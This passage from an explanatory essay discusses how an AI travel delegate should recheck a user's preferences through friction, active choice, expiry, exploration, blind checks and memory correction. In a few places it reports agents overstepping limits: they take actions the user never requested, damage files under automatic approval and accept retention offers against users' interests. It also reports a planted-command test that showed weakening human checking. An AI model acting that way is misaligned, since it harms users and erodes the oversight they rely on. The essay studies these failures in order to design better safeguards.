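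The timing of later questions matters for the same reason. Suppose Ana says in January that she would pay 60 dollars to avoid a layover. If the delegate doesn't ask again until December, it learns only that the amount is now 10. If it also asks in March, after two layovers, she can still remember what she disliked about them, and an answer of 50 is an early sign that her preference is changing. The delegate can then tell her how the layovers came about and let her compare them with a recent nonstop. If she still says 10 dollars after that, it should book the layover, because her January answer is a reason to check her current preference but not to override it.

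## Making the user decide again: friction, active choice and re-confirmation

Asking Ana in March what she would pay to avoid a layover only helps if she thinks about the question. If it arrives as a notice with "keep as is" already selected, she will probably just tap it, and the delegate will record another agreement that is poor evidence of what she wants. A designer who wants a real answer can slow her down before she approves something, remove the pre-selected option, or let a stored preference expire unless she renews it. All of these take up some of the time she hoped to save by delegating.

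### Friction before the decision

Friction is meant to stop Ana from approving a flight without checking it. The app might make her wait, or ask what she wants before it shows the delegate's pick. Asking first also keeps the pick from becoming her reference point. Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt a quick reaction and push the person to reason. They originated in fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists do a similar job.

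In an early test, Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI that recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time made suggestions. In the ordinary versions, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing versions, participants had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then revise.

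| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to replace when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Replaced the ingredient that the AI had wrongly picked | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing recovered a little under half of the performance people had lost by having an AI. It didn't improve performance overall. The three forcing versions did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people answer first over a simple delay.

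Participants found the forcing versions more complex. The benefit depended on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing clearly improved the full answer (both the ingredient and its replacement) only for people high in this trait, from 2% correct to 11%. They were also the only people who liked the forcing versions significantly less. If a company let users switch friction off, those who gain the most from it might do so.

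Forcing devices don't always reduce bias from AI recommendations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three such devices failed to do so, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

Which question users must answer may matter more than the delay it causes. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants were asked to find the plan's hidden assumptions, some were asked a what-if question about how the result would change if a key step were different, some were asked both, and a control group was asked neither. The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental load. Combining the two questions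 may have been useless or even harmful. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, however, so a company choosing between the two by user ratings would have picked the less effective one.

A delegate could ask Ana, "This booking assumes you would accept a long layover for any saving. Is that right?" This question shows her the mistaken assumption, whereas a request to approve the flight would show her only the resulting choice.

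### A reflective assistant against an ordinary one

Friction can also come from a conversation. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) gave 3,793 British and American adults a series of decisions that people often get wrong. One group had no AI, and another could click to consult one. The other two groups had to send an assistant at least one message before answering. One group's assistant gave ordinary advice, while the other's was instructed to ask questions that encouraged reflection, without giving answers.

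In one scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when a library offered a better room for free. Without AI, they kept the hotel 29 percentage points more often if they had paid the full $300 than if they had paid a $30 deposit, although neither payment was refundable. The ordinary assistant cut that gap to 16 points by pointing out that the library was better whatever they had spent. The reflective assistant did not reliably change the gap.

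The ordinary assistant also helped people judge a taxi route by its record rather than by one unlucky trip, and made their estimates less dependent on an arbitrary number. But it made them more vulnerable to a decoy, a clearly inferior magazine subscription that made an expensive one look attractive. In BIT's own trials, the assistant could identify the decoy and still recommend the expensive subscription.

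The reflective assistant had a clear effect only on a pair of moral dilemmas about a runaway train, where it made people's answers more consistent. These dilemmas are the closest of BIT's scenarios to a question of taste because they have no agreed correct answer. But this is a single result, and people can be consistent about a preference they don't really have.

All of these comparisons are shaky because so many people dropped out. The completion rate was 94% without AI, 70% with the ordinary assistant and 65% with the reflective one, and those who stayed differed from those who left. BIT calculated that in the worst case some of the effects could shrink greatly or reverse. When BIT took the assistants away and posed two similar problems, the groups did not differ significantly, so a few minutes of guided reflection didn't create a habit.

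Ana often lacks a fact that reflection can't supply. She can't judge whether the layover is worth it without knowing that the nonstop costs 275 dollars. *AI Watchdog* also summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. Showing both flights side by side makes the check easy.

### No default at all

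The app could go further and select neither flight. Ana would see the 240-dollar flight with the layover and the 275-dollar nonstop, and would have to pick one to continue. Economists call this active choice. It keeps the delegate's guess from becoming the user's choice merely because it was preselected.

In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) studied a large American company that had used active choice for its pension plan almost by accident. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to hand in a form saying whether they wanted to join. The company then moved to a telephone system, under which employees who did nothing stayed out of the plan. Three months after being hired, 69% of the employees who had to choose had joined, compared with 41% of those under the new system. The second group took 30 months to reach the same level.

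The deadline didn't seem to make people careless. Their contribution rates were close to what similar employees chose after 30 months under the telephone system, with less unexplained variation. The change from paper to telephone may account for part of the difference in enrolment, since Carroll, Choi and colleagues couldn't separate its effect from the deadline's.

They also worked out when compulsory choice beats a default. In their model, a person with the wrong default loses L in every period until they change it. Changing it takes some effort, which costs more on some days than on others, so it can make sense to wait for a quiet day. The expected total is

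total = P(act) × average effort when acting + P(wait) × (L + total).

Suppose a wrong setting costs Ana L dollars per trip. Before each trip she can fix it, which takes 10 dollars' worth of effort on a quiet day and 50 on a busy one, with equal chances of each. If she acts only on quiet days, her losses and effort total L + 10 dollars on average. If the app makes her choose immediately, the effort averages 30 dollars' worth. Suppose also that she procrastinates, giving future losses and effort half the weight of today's.

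| Loss per trip from the wrong default | Expected total if she can put it off | Expected total if she must choose now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars | 20 dollars | 30 dollars |
| 30 dollars | 40 dollars | 30 dollars |
| 80 dollars | 30 dollars | 30 dollars |

In the first row, waiting for a quiet day is the better plan. In the last, the mistake costs her enough that she fixes it immediately, even if nothing forces her to choose. Compulsory choice helps in the middle row. On a busy day, waiting will cost her 70 dollars (30 on this trip and 40 expected afterwards), but it feels like 35, so she puts off fixing the mistake, which would have cost her 50.

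Carroll, Choi and colleagues conclude that compulsory choice is best when people have a strong tendency to procrastinate and want very different things. If they procrastinate only a little, some default is better. The result also holds when an employer uses imperfect information to tailor a default to each employee. It then depends on how much employees' wants differ in ways the employer could not predict.

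For a delegate, the equivalent is how far its guesses tend to be from what the user wants. A delegate that has seen Ana choose an aisle seat 30 times should keep choosing one, but it should ask her before buying her first insurance policy, because people who look the same to it may want quite different cover.

Defaults also work better when the user knows less than whoever sets them. Carroll, Choi and colleagues think employees know how much they want to save but often choose investments badly. They suggest making people state a savings rate while leaving the investments on a default. Ana's delegate could likewise ask her once how much she would pay to avoid a layover, and require an answer. It could then apply that answer to every trip and handle ticket classes and booking sites itself.

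The model assumes that people know their default is wrong, and Ana may not. If she doesn't, compulsory choice would help more than the model implies, because it could also show her the mistake. A reminder might not be enough. Among employees at another company who had not joined its pension plan, 3.3% of the 123 who answered a survey about retirement saving joined within four months, compared with 3.7% of those who never answered. A notice saying "your delegate assumes you like cheap fares" could have as little effect if Ana can close it.

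Active choice fails when the person doesn't choose. About 5% of the employees never returned the form, and the company treated them as having declined. Ana's app needs a similar rule for unanswered questions, and that rule is still a default. If the rule is to book nothing, the fare may rise before she answers. She may also pick whichever flight is listed first, just to be finished.

### When a stored preference expires

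With re-confirmation, the delegate uses a default for a limited time and then asks the user about it again. Ana might see the message "I have recorded that you always want the cheapest fare. This entry expires on 1 June." If she doesn't reply, the entry lapses, so the delegate can no longer count her silence as agreement.

Subscriptions provide the best measure of how often people continue with something they don't want because they haven't reconsidered it. Like stored preferences, subscriptions continue until somebody stops them. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) examines ten popular services using records from a large American payment card network. When a card expires or goes missing, the subscriber usually has to enter the new card's details to keep the service, so doing nothing ends the subscription. The services lost about 2% of their original subscribers in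 an ordinary month, but about 8% a month in the two months around a card replacement, which is roughly 12 extra cancellations for every 100 people who signed up.

Einav and colleagues then estimated how often subscribers make an active decision in ordinary months. In their model, an attentive subscriber cancels once the service is worth less to them than its price, while an inattentive one keeps paying. The estimated chance of being attentive in a given month averages 0.18 across the services, ranging from about 0.04 to 0.50. At 0.18, about 30% of subscribers would go six months without making an active decision (0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30). Inattention raised sellers' revenue by an average of 87% compared with full attention, and by between 14% and 230% depending on the service.

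These figures don't prove that all the extra payments were unwanted. Renewing after a card is replaced takes effort, so somebody who likes the service but doesn't get around to entering the new card number also drops out. About 20% of the accounts that stopped paying for at least two months came back within the study's 25 months. Einav and colleagues also fitted a second model, in which everybody pays attention but both cancelling and renewing take effort, and used it to estimate the extra revenue at 120%. They can't distinguish between the two explanations with their data, though they suspect inattention matters more. In *Discussion*, a set of slides on the study, Strulov-Shlain agrees that many subscribers would not sign up again if their subscription suddenly ended, but adds that how bad this is depends on why they don't cancel.

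Ana may review her preference for cheap fares even less often than people review their subscriptions, because subscribers see a charge every month and her preference never appears on a statement.

Einav and colleagues estimate that requiring an active choice every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue from inattention, or 48% in the second model. Asking twice a year would thus remove nearly half as much of this revenue as asking monthly, with a sixth of the interruptions. The estimate assumes that prices and the number of people signing up stay the same, but both could change under such a rule.

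### A schedule for Ana

The right interval depends on how quickly a preference goes out of date and how much damage it does afterwards. Let k be the cost to Ana of answering a question, n the number of trips between questions, h the chance per trip that a correct entry becomes wrong, and ℓ the average loss per trip while it stays wrong. If h is small, an entry that goes wrong stays wrong for about half the interval, so

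cost per trip ≈ k/n + h × ℓ × n/2.

The cost is lowest when

n = √(2k / (h × ℓ)).

Suppose answering takes 3 dollars' worth of Ana's time, the entry has a 1% chance of going out of date on each trip, and an outdated entry costs her 15 dollars per trip. Then n is about 6, which means asking once a year if she flies every two months. If an outdated entry costs her four times as much, the delegate should ask twice as often.

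A fixed interval misses some kinds of change, so a good schedule would combine several triggers.

| Trigger | Example for Ana | What it catches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Once a year | Slow changes of taste | Comes too late after a sudden change |
| Number of uses | After the second layover the delegate books | Early signs that she is adapting to its picks | Rarely reaches entries the delegate seldom uses |
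| Stakes | Before a large or non-refundable purchase | Mistakes she can't easily undo | Misses small losses that add up |
| Life events | After a new job, a move, a birth or a separation | Entries that go out of date overnight | Requires the delegate to know about the event |

The last trigger raises a privacy problem, because the delegate may have to read Ana's messages to learn about a separation. She could tell it herself, but she is unlikely to think of updating a travel profile that week.

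When information expires because the user hasn't re-confirmed it, the delegate should also keep it but act more cautiously. If Ana ignores the question about fares, the delegate can keep ranking flights by price, but it should check with her before booking instead of telling her afterwards. It should keep treating an allergy as current until she says it has gone.

### Why prompts wear out

The more questions Ana receives, the less attention she can give each one. People also respond less to a signal that keeps arriving with no consequence, which psychologists call habituation. Hospitals have a version of this problem called alert fatigue, in which staff who see many unimportant warnings start to dismiss the important ones too.

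Suppose Ana has the patience to read ten questions a month properly and taps through the rest. If her delegate sends ten, she reads the one about layovers, but if it sends 50, the chance that she reads it falls to one in five. More questions may also use up her patience sooner. In Anthropic's test with the planted command, refusals became rarer as the session went on.

Some people eventually turn off confirmation prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents that damaged users' files. In 80 of them, the agent had acted under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval causes no problems.

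Asking users less often doesn't guarantee that they scrutinize each request more, either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. A second group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. A third group left the decisions to an AI reviewer.

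The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But they blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than asking participants to approve each action did, and 14.5 points fewer than the AI reviewer. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, 133 did so because participants approved them when asked.

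Fatigue had little time to build up in one short session, so 18 prompts a day might work much less well after a month. The popularity of "ask" still matters for re-confirmation, because if the delegate offers Ana "ask me each time", she can postpone the decision to a moment when she is in a hurry. Asking her for a dollar amount instead makes her decide now.

Users have limited attention, so the delegate should save its questions for where they help most. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts show whether the user could reverse an action, and add stronger warnings or an extra confirmation when reversing it would be difficult. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using friction only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision a lot, taking the AI's uncertainty into account. But a delegate in the confidence loop described earlier will be confident in its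 mistake, so it also has to ask some questions on a fixed schedule or at random.

### Signs that the user has stopped deciding

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an agent wears down the skills and attention needed to supervise it. They also describe a feedback loop in which companies train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce easily skimmed work. The position paper has no experiments of its own, but it lists warning signs that a company could measure.

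| Warning sign | What it might look like for Ana | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter while approvals stay level | She approves in two seconds instead of 40 | Draws on research into AI-assisted decisions |
| Disagreement falls over time | She hasn't changed a flight since spring | Draws on research into alert fatigue in clinics |
| The user doesn't seek more information when stakes rise | She opens no details for a 2,000-dollar trip | New proposal, untested |
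| The user misses planted errors | She approves a booking with a deliberate mistake | Anthropic's planted command exposed poor checking |
| The agent's messages get easier to skim as the user tires | Its notices shrink to a fare and a button | New proposal, untested |

Most of these signs have an innocent explanation. Ana may approve faster because the delegate has got better, and a notice may be short because the trip is simple. A planted error is the clearest test, since the company knows what she should have caught. But it works only if the company can stop the booking before it costs her anything. Measuring how carefully Ana checks also means recording how long she reads and what she opens. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use such data to judge staff, and a company that sells travel could use it to find out when Ana is least careful.

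The evidence for the countermeasures on their list is uneven. Two of them, recording one's own view first and delaying the AI's answer, were among the devices tested in the meal experiment, where they reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it. A third, asking what assumption an approval rests on, resembles the question that worked best for Ghosh and colleagues, though BIT's broader reflective questions mostly had no clear effect. Yan's experiment tested something close to a fourth, limits that the user sets in advance, with poor results. Breaks, task rotation and a second reviewer make sense in an office, but Ana has no colleague to take over or check her holiday bookings.

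For the workplace, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the task without AI, to keep up the skills they need to judge its work. Ana could do the same by booking one trip a year herself. It might take her an hour, but she would see what nonstop flights cost and when they leave, and the delegate would have one example of a choice it had not influenced.

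## Testing the model by exploration and blind checks

If Ana books one trip a year herself, her delegate sees one choice a year that it did not influence. It can gather such evidence faster through exploration, which means deliberately offering options it doesn't rank first to test its ranking. A delegate that always books its favourite can't do this. Even after booking a hundred flights with layovers, it would have learned nothing new about how Ana feels about nonstops, because it never offered her one.

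### How a favourite gets locked in

Statisticians study this as a bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit" slot machines. A player chooses repeatedly among options of unknown value and sees only the result of the chosen option. A "greedy" player always takes the option with the best average result so far.

Suppose Ana would be happy with 80% of nonstop flights and 50% of flights with a layover. Her delegate tries one of each and is greedy from then on. The nonstop has a 20% chance of going badly, perhaps because of a delay, and the layover flight has a 50% chance of going well, so both happen 10% of the time. In that case, the nonstop's average is zero and the layover's will always be above zero, so the delegate never books another nonstop. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) has an example in which the greedy rule gets stuck a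 quarter of the time. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes proofs that the greedy rule still has a substantial chance of failing even after many initial trials of each option.

Greedy choice does work in some problems. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) gives the example of two options whose average values add up to a known total, so learning about one also reveals the other. Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues prove in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (2018) that, for one class of problems, small random variations in circumstances can replace deliberate exploration. Ana's fares vary in this way, and her delegate will book a nonstop whenever one happens to be cheapest. But a bandit player sees a payoff after every choice, while Ana usually doesn't respond to her delegate's bookings. Her silence is weak evidence, so exploration helps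 only if it also gets her to respond.

### Two rules for exploring

The simplest rule reserves a fixed share of occasions, say one in ten, for an option picked at random. Another rule, Thompson sampling, offers each option with a probability equal to the estimated chance that it is the best one. The delegate randomly draws a plausible value for each option, given the evidence so far, and offers the option with the highest draw. It therefore sometimes offers options whose value is uncertain, but rarely offers clearly bad ones.

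Suppose the fixed rule shows Ana a nonstop on one booking in ten. The chance that she has seen at least one after n bookings is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

The table compares this with Thompson sampling, assuming the delegate's confidence in "always wants the cheapest fare" stays the same until it shows her a nonstop flight.

| Rule | Chance of showing a nonstop on each booking | Bookings until she has probably seen one | Bookings until the chance is 90% |
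|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | 10% | 7 | 22 |
| Thompson sampling, 70% confident | 30% | 2 | 7 |
| Thompson sampling, 99.9% confident | 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 |

At six flights a year, 22 bookings take more than three and a half years. If Ana reads only 30% of what the delegate sends her, she needs 23 bookings to have an even chance of noticing a nonstop flight.

Thompson sampling is faster when the delegate's confidence is low, and it wastes few offers on settled questions. But it relies on that confidence, which can be badly wrong. In the confidence loop described earlier, five silences raised a delegate's confidence above 99.9%. At that level, Ana would probably wait over a century for a nonstop. The fixed rule doesn't depend on confidence, so a designer could use Thompson sampling with a minimum share of exploration.

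A video app makes so many recommendations that it can explore at random times. Ana flies too rarely for her delegate to rely on chance alone, so it should show her a nonstop on her first or second booking and explore at random after that.

### Choosing an experiment that teaches something

Ana may also be wrong about her own tastes, and more experience won't necessarily correct her. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it*, model a person who learns what they like by trying things. Each experience combines several features, and the person feels only the total, plus some random noise. They revise their beliefs when the total surprises them. On average,

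surprise = sum over all features of amount × (true value − believed value).

Suppose every flight the delegate books leaves early and has a layover. An early departure is really worth 10 dollars to Ana, because she likes arriving by lunchtime, and a layover is worth −60. She believes the early departure is worth −20 and the layover −30. Both pairs add up to −50 dollars, so each trip feels about as bad as she expected. She could take a hundred such trips and still blame the early departure for part of the layover's effect. A single early nonstop flight would reveal the mistake, because she would expect −20 and get +10.

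In the model, people learn fastest over the long run if they try each feature alone and equally often. Ana can't try a layover without a flight, so the closest she can come is to change one feature at a time.

A delegate can also choose informative experiments without knowing her tastes, using only a record of which features occurred together. Suppose Ana has taken five early flights with layovers, one early nonstop and one later flight with a layover. Counting how often each feature occurred, alone and with the other, gives the matrix

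Z = [6 5; 5 6].

Its eigenvalues are 11 and 1, so the record holds 11 units of information about the combined value of the two features but only one about the difference between them. Another trip of the usual kind, scaled to a standard size, raises the 11 to 12, and the ratio between the eigenvalues rises from 11 to 12. A trip with more of one feature and less of the other than usual raises the 1 to 2 instead, and the ratio falls to 5.5. Della Lena and colleagues prove that this "correlation-breaking" choice is the best single step for someone who doesn't know the person's tastes, and that repeating the most common combination slows learning the most.

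These theorems apply to people who learn like statisticians and whose true tastes never change, so they can't predict how quickly a real traveller would learn. But they show that a company may not want its customers to learn. In the model, a monopolist that knows nothing about customers' tastes but expects them to be disappointed does best by repeating the popular combinations.

### Who pays for the experiment

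Kannan and colleagues point out that in lending or drug trials, exploration sacrifices one person's well-being for the possible benefit of others. Ana's case is fairer because she benefits from what her delegate learns, but she also bears any harm from its exploration.

Suppose the delegate is 70% sure that she always wants the cheapest fare. If it is right, booking her the 275-dollar nonstop instead of the 240-dollar flight wastes 35 dollars. If it is wrong, she gains 25. The experiment therefore costs her

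0.7 × 35 − 0.3 × 25 = 17 dollars

on average. Showing her both flights and letting her pick costs only the time it takes to read them, which she values at about 3 dollars, and her answer is clearer than silence after a booking. A delegate should therefore propose its experiments and leave the decision to her. It should also keep them to cheap choices that she can reverse. An unfamiliar brand of pasta is a reasonable test, but a different health insurer is not, and neither is a dish that might contain peanuts.

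Ana should also know which offers are experiments, or she may mistake one for advice. Many recommender systems hide experiments among ordinary suggestions. Kim (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems*, had people choose a film twice, once with random films mixed into the recommendations and once with the random films in a separate, labelled panel. The 94 people in the analysis interacted with an average of 1.71 random films when these were labelled and 0.97 when they were hidden. They interacted with the ordinary recommendations about equally often in both versions. They were also more satisfied with the labelled version (3.30 out of 4, compared with 3.01) and trusted it slightly more.

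The label may not explain the whole effect, since moving the random films to their own panel also made the main list more relevant. Still, telling people about the experiment did not put them off, and the system collected more evidence.

The size of the list matters too. Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn* describes a study in which over 600 people chose a film with the help of five recommendations, zero to five of which were random. One or two random films had no significant effect on how relevant or helpful people found the list. With three or more, ratings fell and people interacted with the recommendations much less. A delegate that shows only one flight can't experiment this way, because a random pick would replace the whole list. It should show the exploratory flight next to its usual choice.

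### What happened when recommenders explored

Larger trials on live platforms suggest that exploration can improve people's experience, depending on what the platform shows them. In *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested several methods on a Google platform with billions of users. One method that only made the recommendations more varied did not significantly increase users' enjoyment, and a stronger version did slightly worse.

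Another method gave the recommender four times the usual reward when a user enjoyed something on a topic they hadn't touched in the past week, but nothing extra if they didn't enjoy it. This version increased enjoyment and brought people back on more days. Over six weeks, its users engaged with more topics than the comparison group, and the gap kept growing. Yet its accuracy score for predicting users' choices in offline tests fell from 0.070 to 0.063. A company that judged its delegate only by how well it predicted past choices would have rejected the better system.

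Short trials can mislead in the same way. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su et al., 2023) reports that ordinary tests of exploration often find no effect or a negative one because they miss its long-term benefits. Some of those benefits come from discovering good videos that the platform can then show other people, so a delegate with one user wouldn't get them.

Well-chosen experiments also seem to work better than frequent ones. In the live trial reported in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025), a platform showed fewer exploratory items but matched them to users more carefully, and satisfaction with those items rose. In *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026), Li and Tuzhilin chose items that viewers knew a little about but had not yet explored. On a large Asian streaming service, this increased clicks, views and viewing time, especially among people with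 long viewing histories.

New users may tolerate less exploration. In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) analyzed past data on film and music choices and found that exploration stopped helping sooner for people with short histories. However, their main measure was whether a recommender listed the item the person chose next, which counts against anything the person had never come across. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for delegates, which have the least information about their newest users. Asking those users a few direct questions may work better than showing them unusual options.

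None of these platforms bought anything for its users, and people can click more without being better off. The trials show that a service can explore without ruining the experience, but they don't show how much exploration Ana would accept from a delegate.

### The blind check

Exploration tests particular options. To find out how often the delegate is right overall, a company can use a blind check. On a random sample of decisions, the software records the delegate's pick but hides it. Ana then sees the options in random order, with none pre-selected, and makes her own choice. The software books that choice and scores whether the two agree:

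agreement rate = matching choices / blind checks.

A few checks aren't enough to distinguish a good delegate from a mediocre one. Suppose a delegate passes if it disagrees with Ana no more than a set number of times.

| Blind checks | Disagreements allowed | Chance that a delegate with 95% agreement passes | Chance that one with 80% agreement passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 38% |
| 20 | 2 | 92% | 21% |
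| 30 | 2 | 81% | 4% |
| 40 | 4 | 95% | 8% |

It takes about 30 checks to pass the better delegate at least four times in five while passing the worse one less than one time in 20. A delegate that buys 30 groceries a week could run three blind checks a week and finish in ten weeks. For Ana's flights, 30 checks would take five years, even if she chose every flight herself. She could instead pick one flight from each of 30 sample pairs in one sitting, although people may spend imaginary money more freely than their own.

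A high score can also hide a persistent error. If a nonstop costs up to 60 dollars extra on only one trip in 20, a delegate with the wrong line about cheap fares still agrees with Ana 95% of the time. To test that line, the company should add pairs of flights where the choice depends on it, such as the 240-dollar and 275-dollar flights. A few such pairs would probably expose the error, but they should not count toward the overall score because they are not a random sample.

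Some disagreements will come from Ana's own inconsistency, since people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. If she repeats her own choices 90% of the time, a delegate that agrees with her on 88% has little room to improve. Giving her a few of the same pairs again some weeks later would show how consistent she is.

Defaults don't affect the agreement rate, because Ana has to choose and sees neither a default nor a recommendation. This holds only if the list includes flights the delegate would normally filter out.

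A blind check alone can't detect a change that has already happened, though. If a year of layovers has made Ana fond of them, she will pick the layover without any prompting, and the delegate will get a perfect score. The same goes for a mistaken belief, such as her idea that the early start is what ruins her trips. To notice such a change, the company would also need checks from before the delegate's first booking.

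### People who don't want to be tested

Ana hired a delegate so she could stop thinking about flights, and she might reasonably object that she never agreed to be its test subject. Companies have commercial reasons to take that objection seriously. *UnifiedRL* (2024), which describes an industrial recommender, warns that too much exploration seriously harms users' experience and can drive them away. The people in the film experiments had also come to browse, while Ana wants her booking finished.

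The objection is convincing against hidden experiments and bookings made just to see how she reacts, but much weaker against a labelled offer she can ignore. A good human travel agent would occasionally ask, "There's a nonstop for 35 dollars more. Would you like it?", and few customers would feel experimented on. If the delegate asks on one booking in ten, and each question takes 3 dollars' worth of her time, asking costs her an average of 30 cents a booking, compared with 25 dollars for one wrong booking of the kind in the example.

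She should still be able to turn the offers off. If she does, the delegate can't test its guesses about her and has no grounds to become more confident in them, so it should tell her which ones remain untested. For example, it could say "I have never shown you a nonstop," which would be enough for her to decide whether she wants to see one.

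## Whether a user's correction reaches the model

Suppose Ana asks to see a nonstop flight, books it, and tells her delegate, "No long layovers." Booking the flight is an override, but she means the sentence as a correction. The delegate has to take five steps for the correction to change her later trips, and each can fail.

| Step | How "no long layovers" can fail |
|---|---|
| Record it | The delegate changes the flight but saves nothing about layovers |
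| Give it the right scope | It applies the sentence to this trip only, or pays 400 dollars extra to avoid a 50-minute connection |
| Let it displace older entries | "Always wants the cheapest fare" stays in the model, along with "budget traveller", which the delegate derived from it |
| Retrieve it later | A search of its memory for "flight to Lisbon" returns a dozen cheap bookings but not the sentence |
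| Act on it | The delegate has the sentence in view and books the layover anyway |

If each of the five steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the correction would get through only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Ana can't tell which step failed, because every failure gives her another layover.

### Corrections nobody announces

A correction is easiest to record when the user states it outright, but people often reveal a change without announcing it. Ana might only mention that her back now hurts when she sits in airport chairs. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems notice such changes. Each of its 400 scenarios places two remarks far apart in a long chat history. In one scenario, a user says they cycle to work every day and later mentions a broken leg.

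The researchers then ask the model three questions. First, they ask directly whether the user still cycles to work. Second, they ask for a maintenance plan, as if the user still rode every day. Third, they ask for an ordinary commuting plan without mentioning the bike or the leg.

| System | Direct question | Question assuming the old fact | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% |
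| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem, a memory tool | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% |

Gemini's overall score of 55.2% was the best of any existing system, although all the models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026. Some of the failures are debatable, since somebody with a broken leg may still want a maintenance plan for their bike. In another scenario, the assistant is supposed to infer that a user has left Portland because they found a desert scorpion in their boot, but the user could be on holiday, so a cautious delegate would ask.

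### How far a correction should reach

A delegate told "no long layovers" has to work out how long is too long, how much Ana would pay to avoid one, and whether the rule covers a trip she books for her brother. The preference it already holds has limits too. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who usually wants the cheapest way to travel but is now planning a trip with tired parents and knee pain to consider, so the right answer is a direct or accessible route.

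DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 79% of such questions correctly when it read the whole conversation, but 28% when it relied on the memory tool Mem0. It applied the old preference too widely slightly more often with Mem0 (21%, up from 17%), so most of the extra errors must have another cause, perhaps details that Mem0 didn't keep.

Users can help by saying what an instruction rules out. In *SovereignPA-Bench*, Liu (2026) had 17 open-weight models make bookings and cancel subscriptions on simulated websites designed to serve their own interests. In some cancellation tasks, the site offered a discount or a one-month pause before letting the agent finish. When the user had ruled out such offers in advance, no agent accepted one in 1,343 attempts. When the user had only asked to cancel, agents accepted 168 times in another 1,343 attempts, and all 168 acceptances came from agents running on four of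 the models.

### When the old entry stays

A new memory entry doesn't automatically remove the one it contradicts. As LightMem stored new remarks in the *STALE* scenarios, its search found the outdated entry 60.5% of the time, but it flagged only 3.3% of those entries for updating. Otherwise, the old entry stayed in memory alongside the new one.

Models often answer incorrectly when a memory tool gives them both a user's old preference and the new one. In Xiang and colleagues' tests of changed preferences, a small model, Qwen3-8B, received both from the memory tool A-Mem in 98.57% of cases, but answered only 24.06% of those correctly. With another tool, Mem0, it was right 53% of the time when it received only the new preference and 26% when it received both, though the comparison is loose because the questions were different. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did much better, answering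 73% of all the changed-preference questions correctly with A-Mem and 78% when it read the full conversation.

An old preference can also affect an answer after the model has recognised the new one. When one user asked for resources on Indian classical music theory, the agent recommended suitable ones but tied them to the user's former interest in Pacific Island texts and rhythms. Similarly, Ana's delegate might book a nonstop flight but choose the 5 a.m. departure because it is 20 dollars cheaper.

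Asking the delegate to think again may not help. When the researchers followed DeepSeek's answers with "Are you sure?", its average accuracy fell by 10 to 28 percentage points, depending on the memory system. Ana should probably tell the delegate what is wrong with the booking instead.

Traits derived from an old entry are harder to remove, because the correction may not mention them. If the delegate has concluded from the cheap flights that Ana is a budget traveller, it may keep booking hostels after it stops booking layovers. Chao and colleagues found a similar weakness in Gemini. On direct questions, it recognised 92% of changes when both remarks concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, but 69% when a change in one fact undermined another, as when the broken leg rules out cycling. As described earlier, an agent can also infer a deleted rule again from the records the rule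 produced.

### Finding the correction months later

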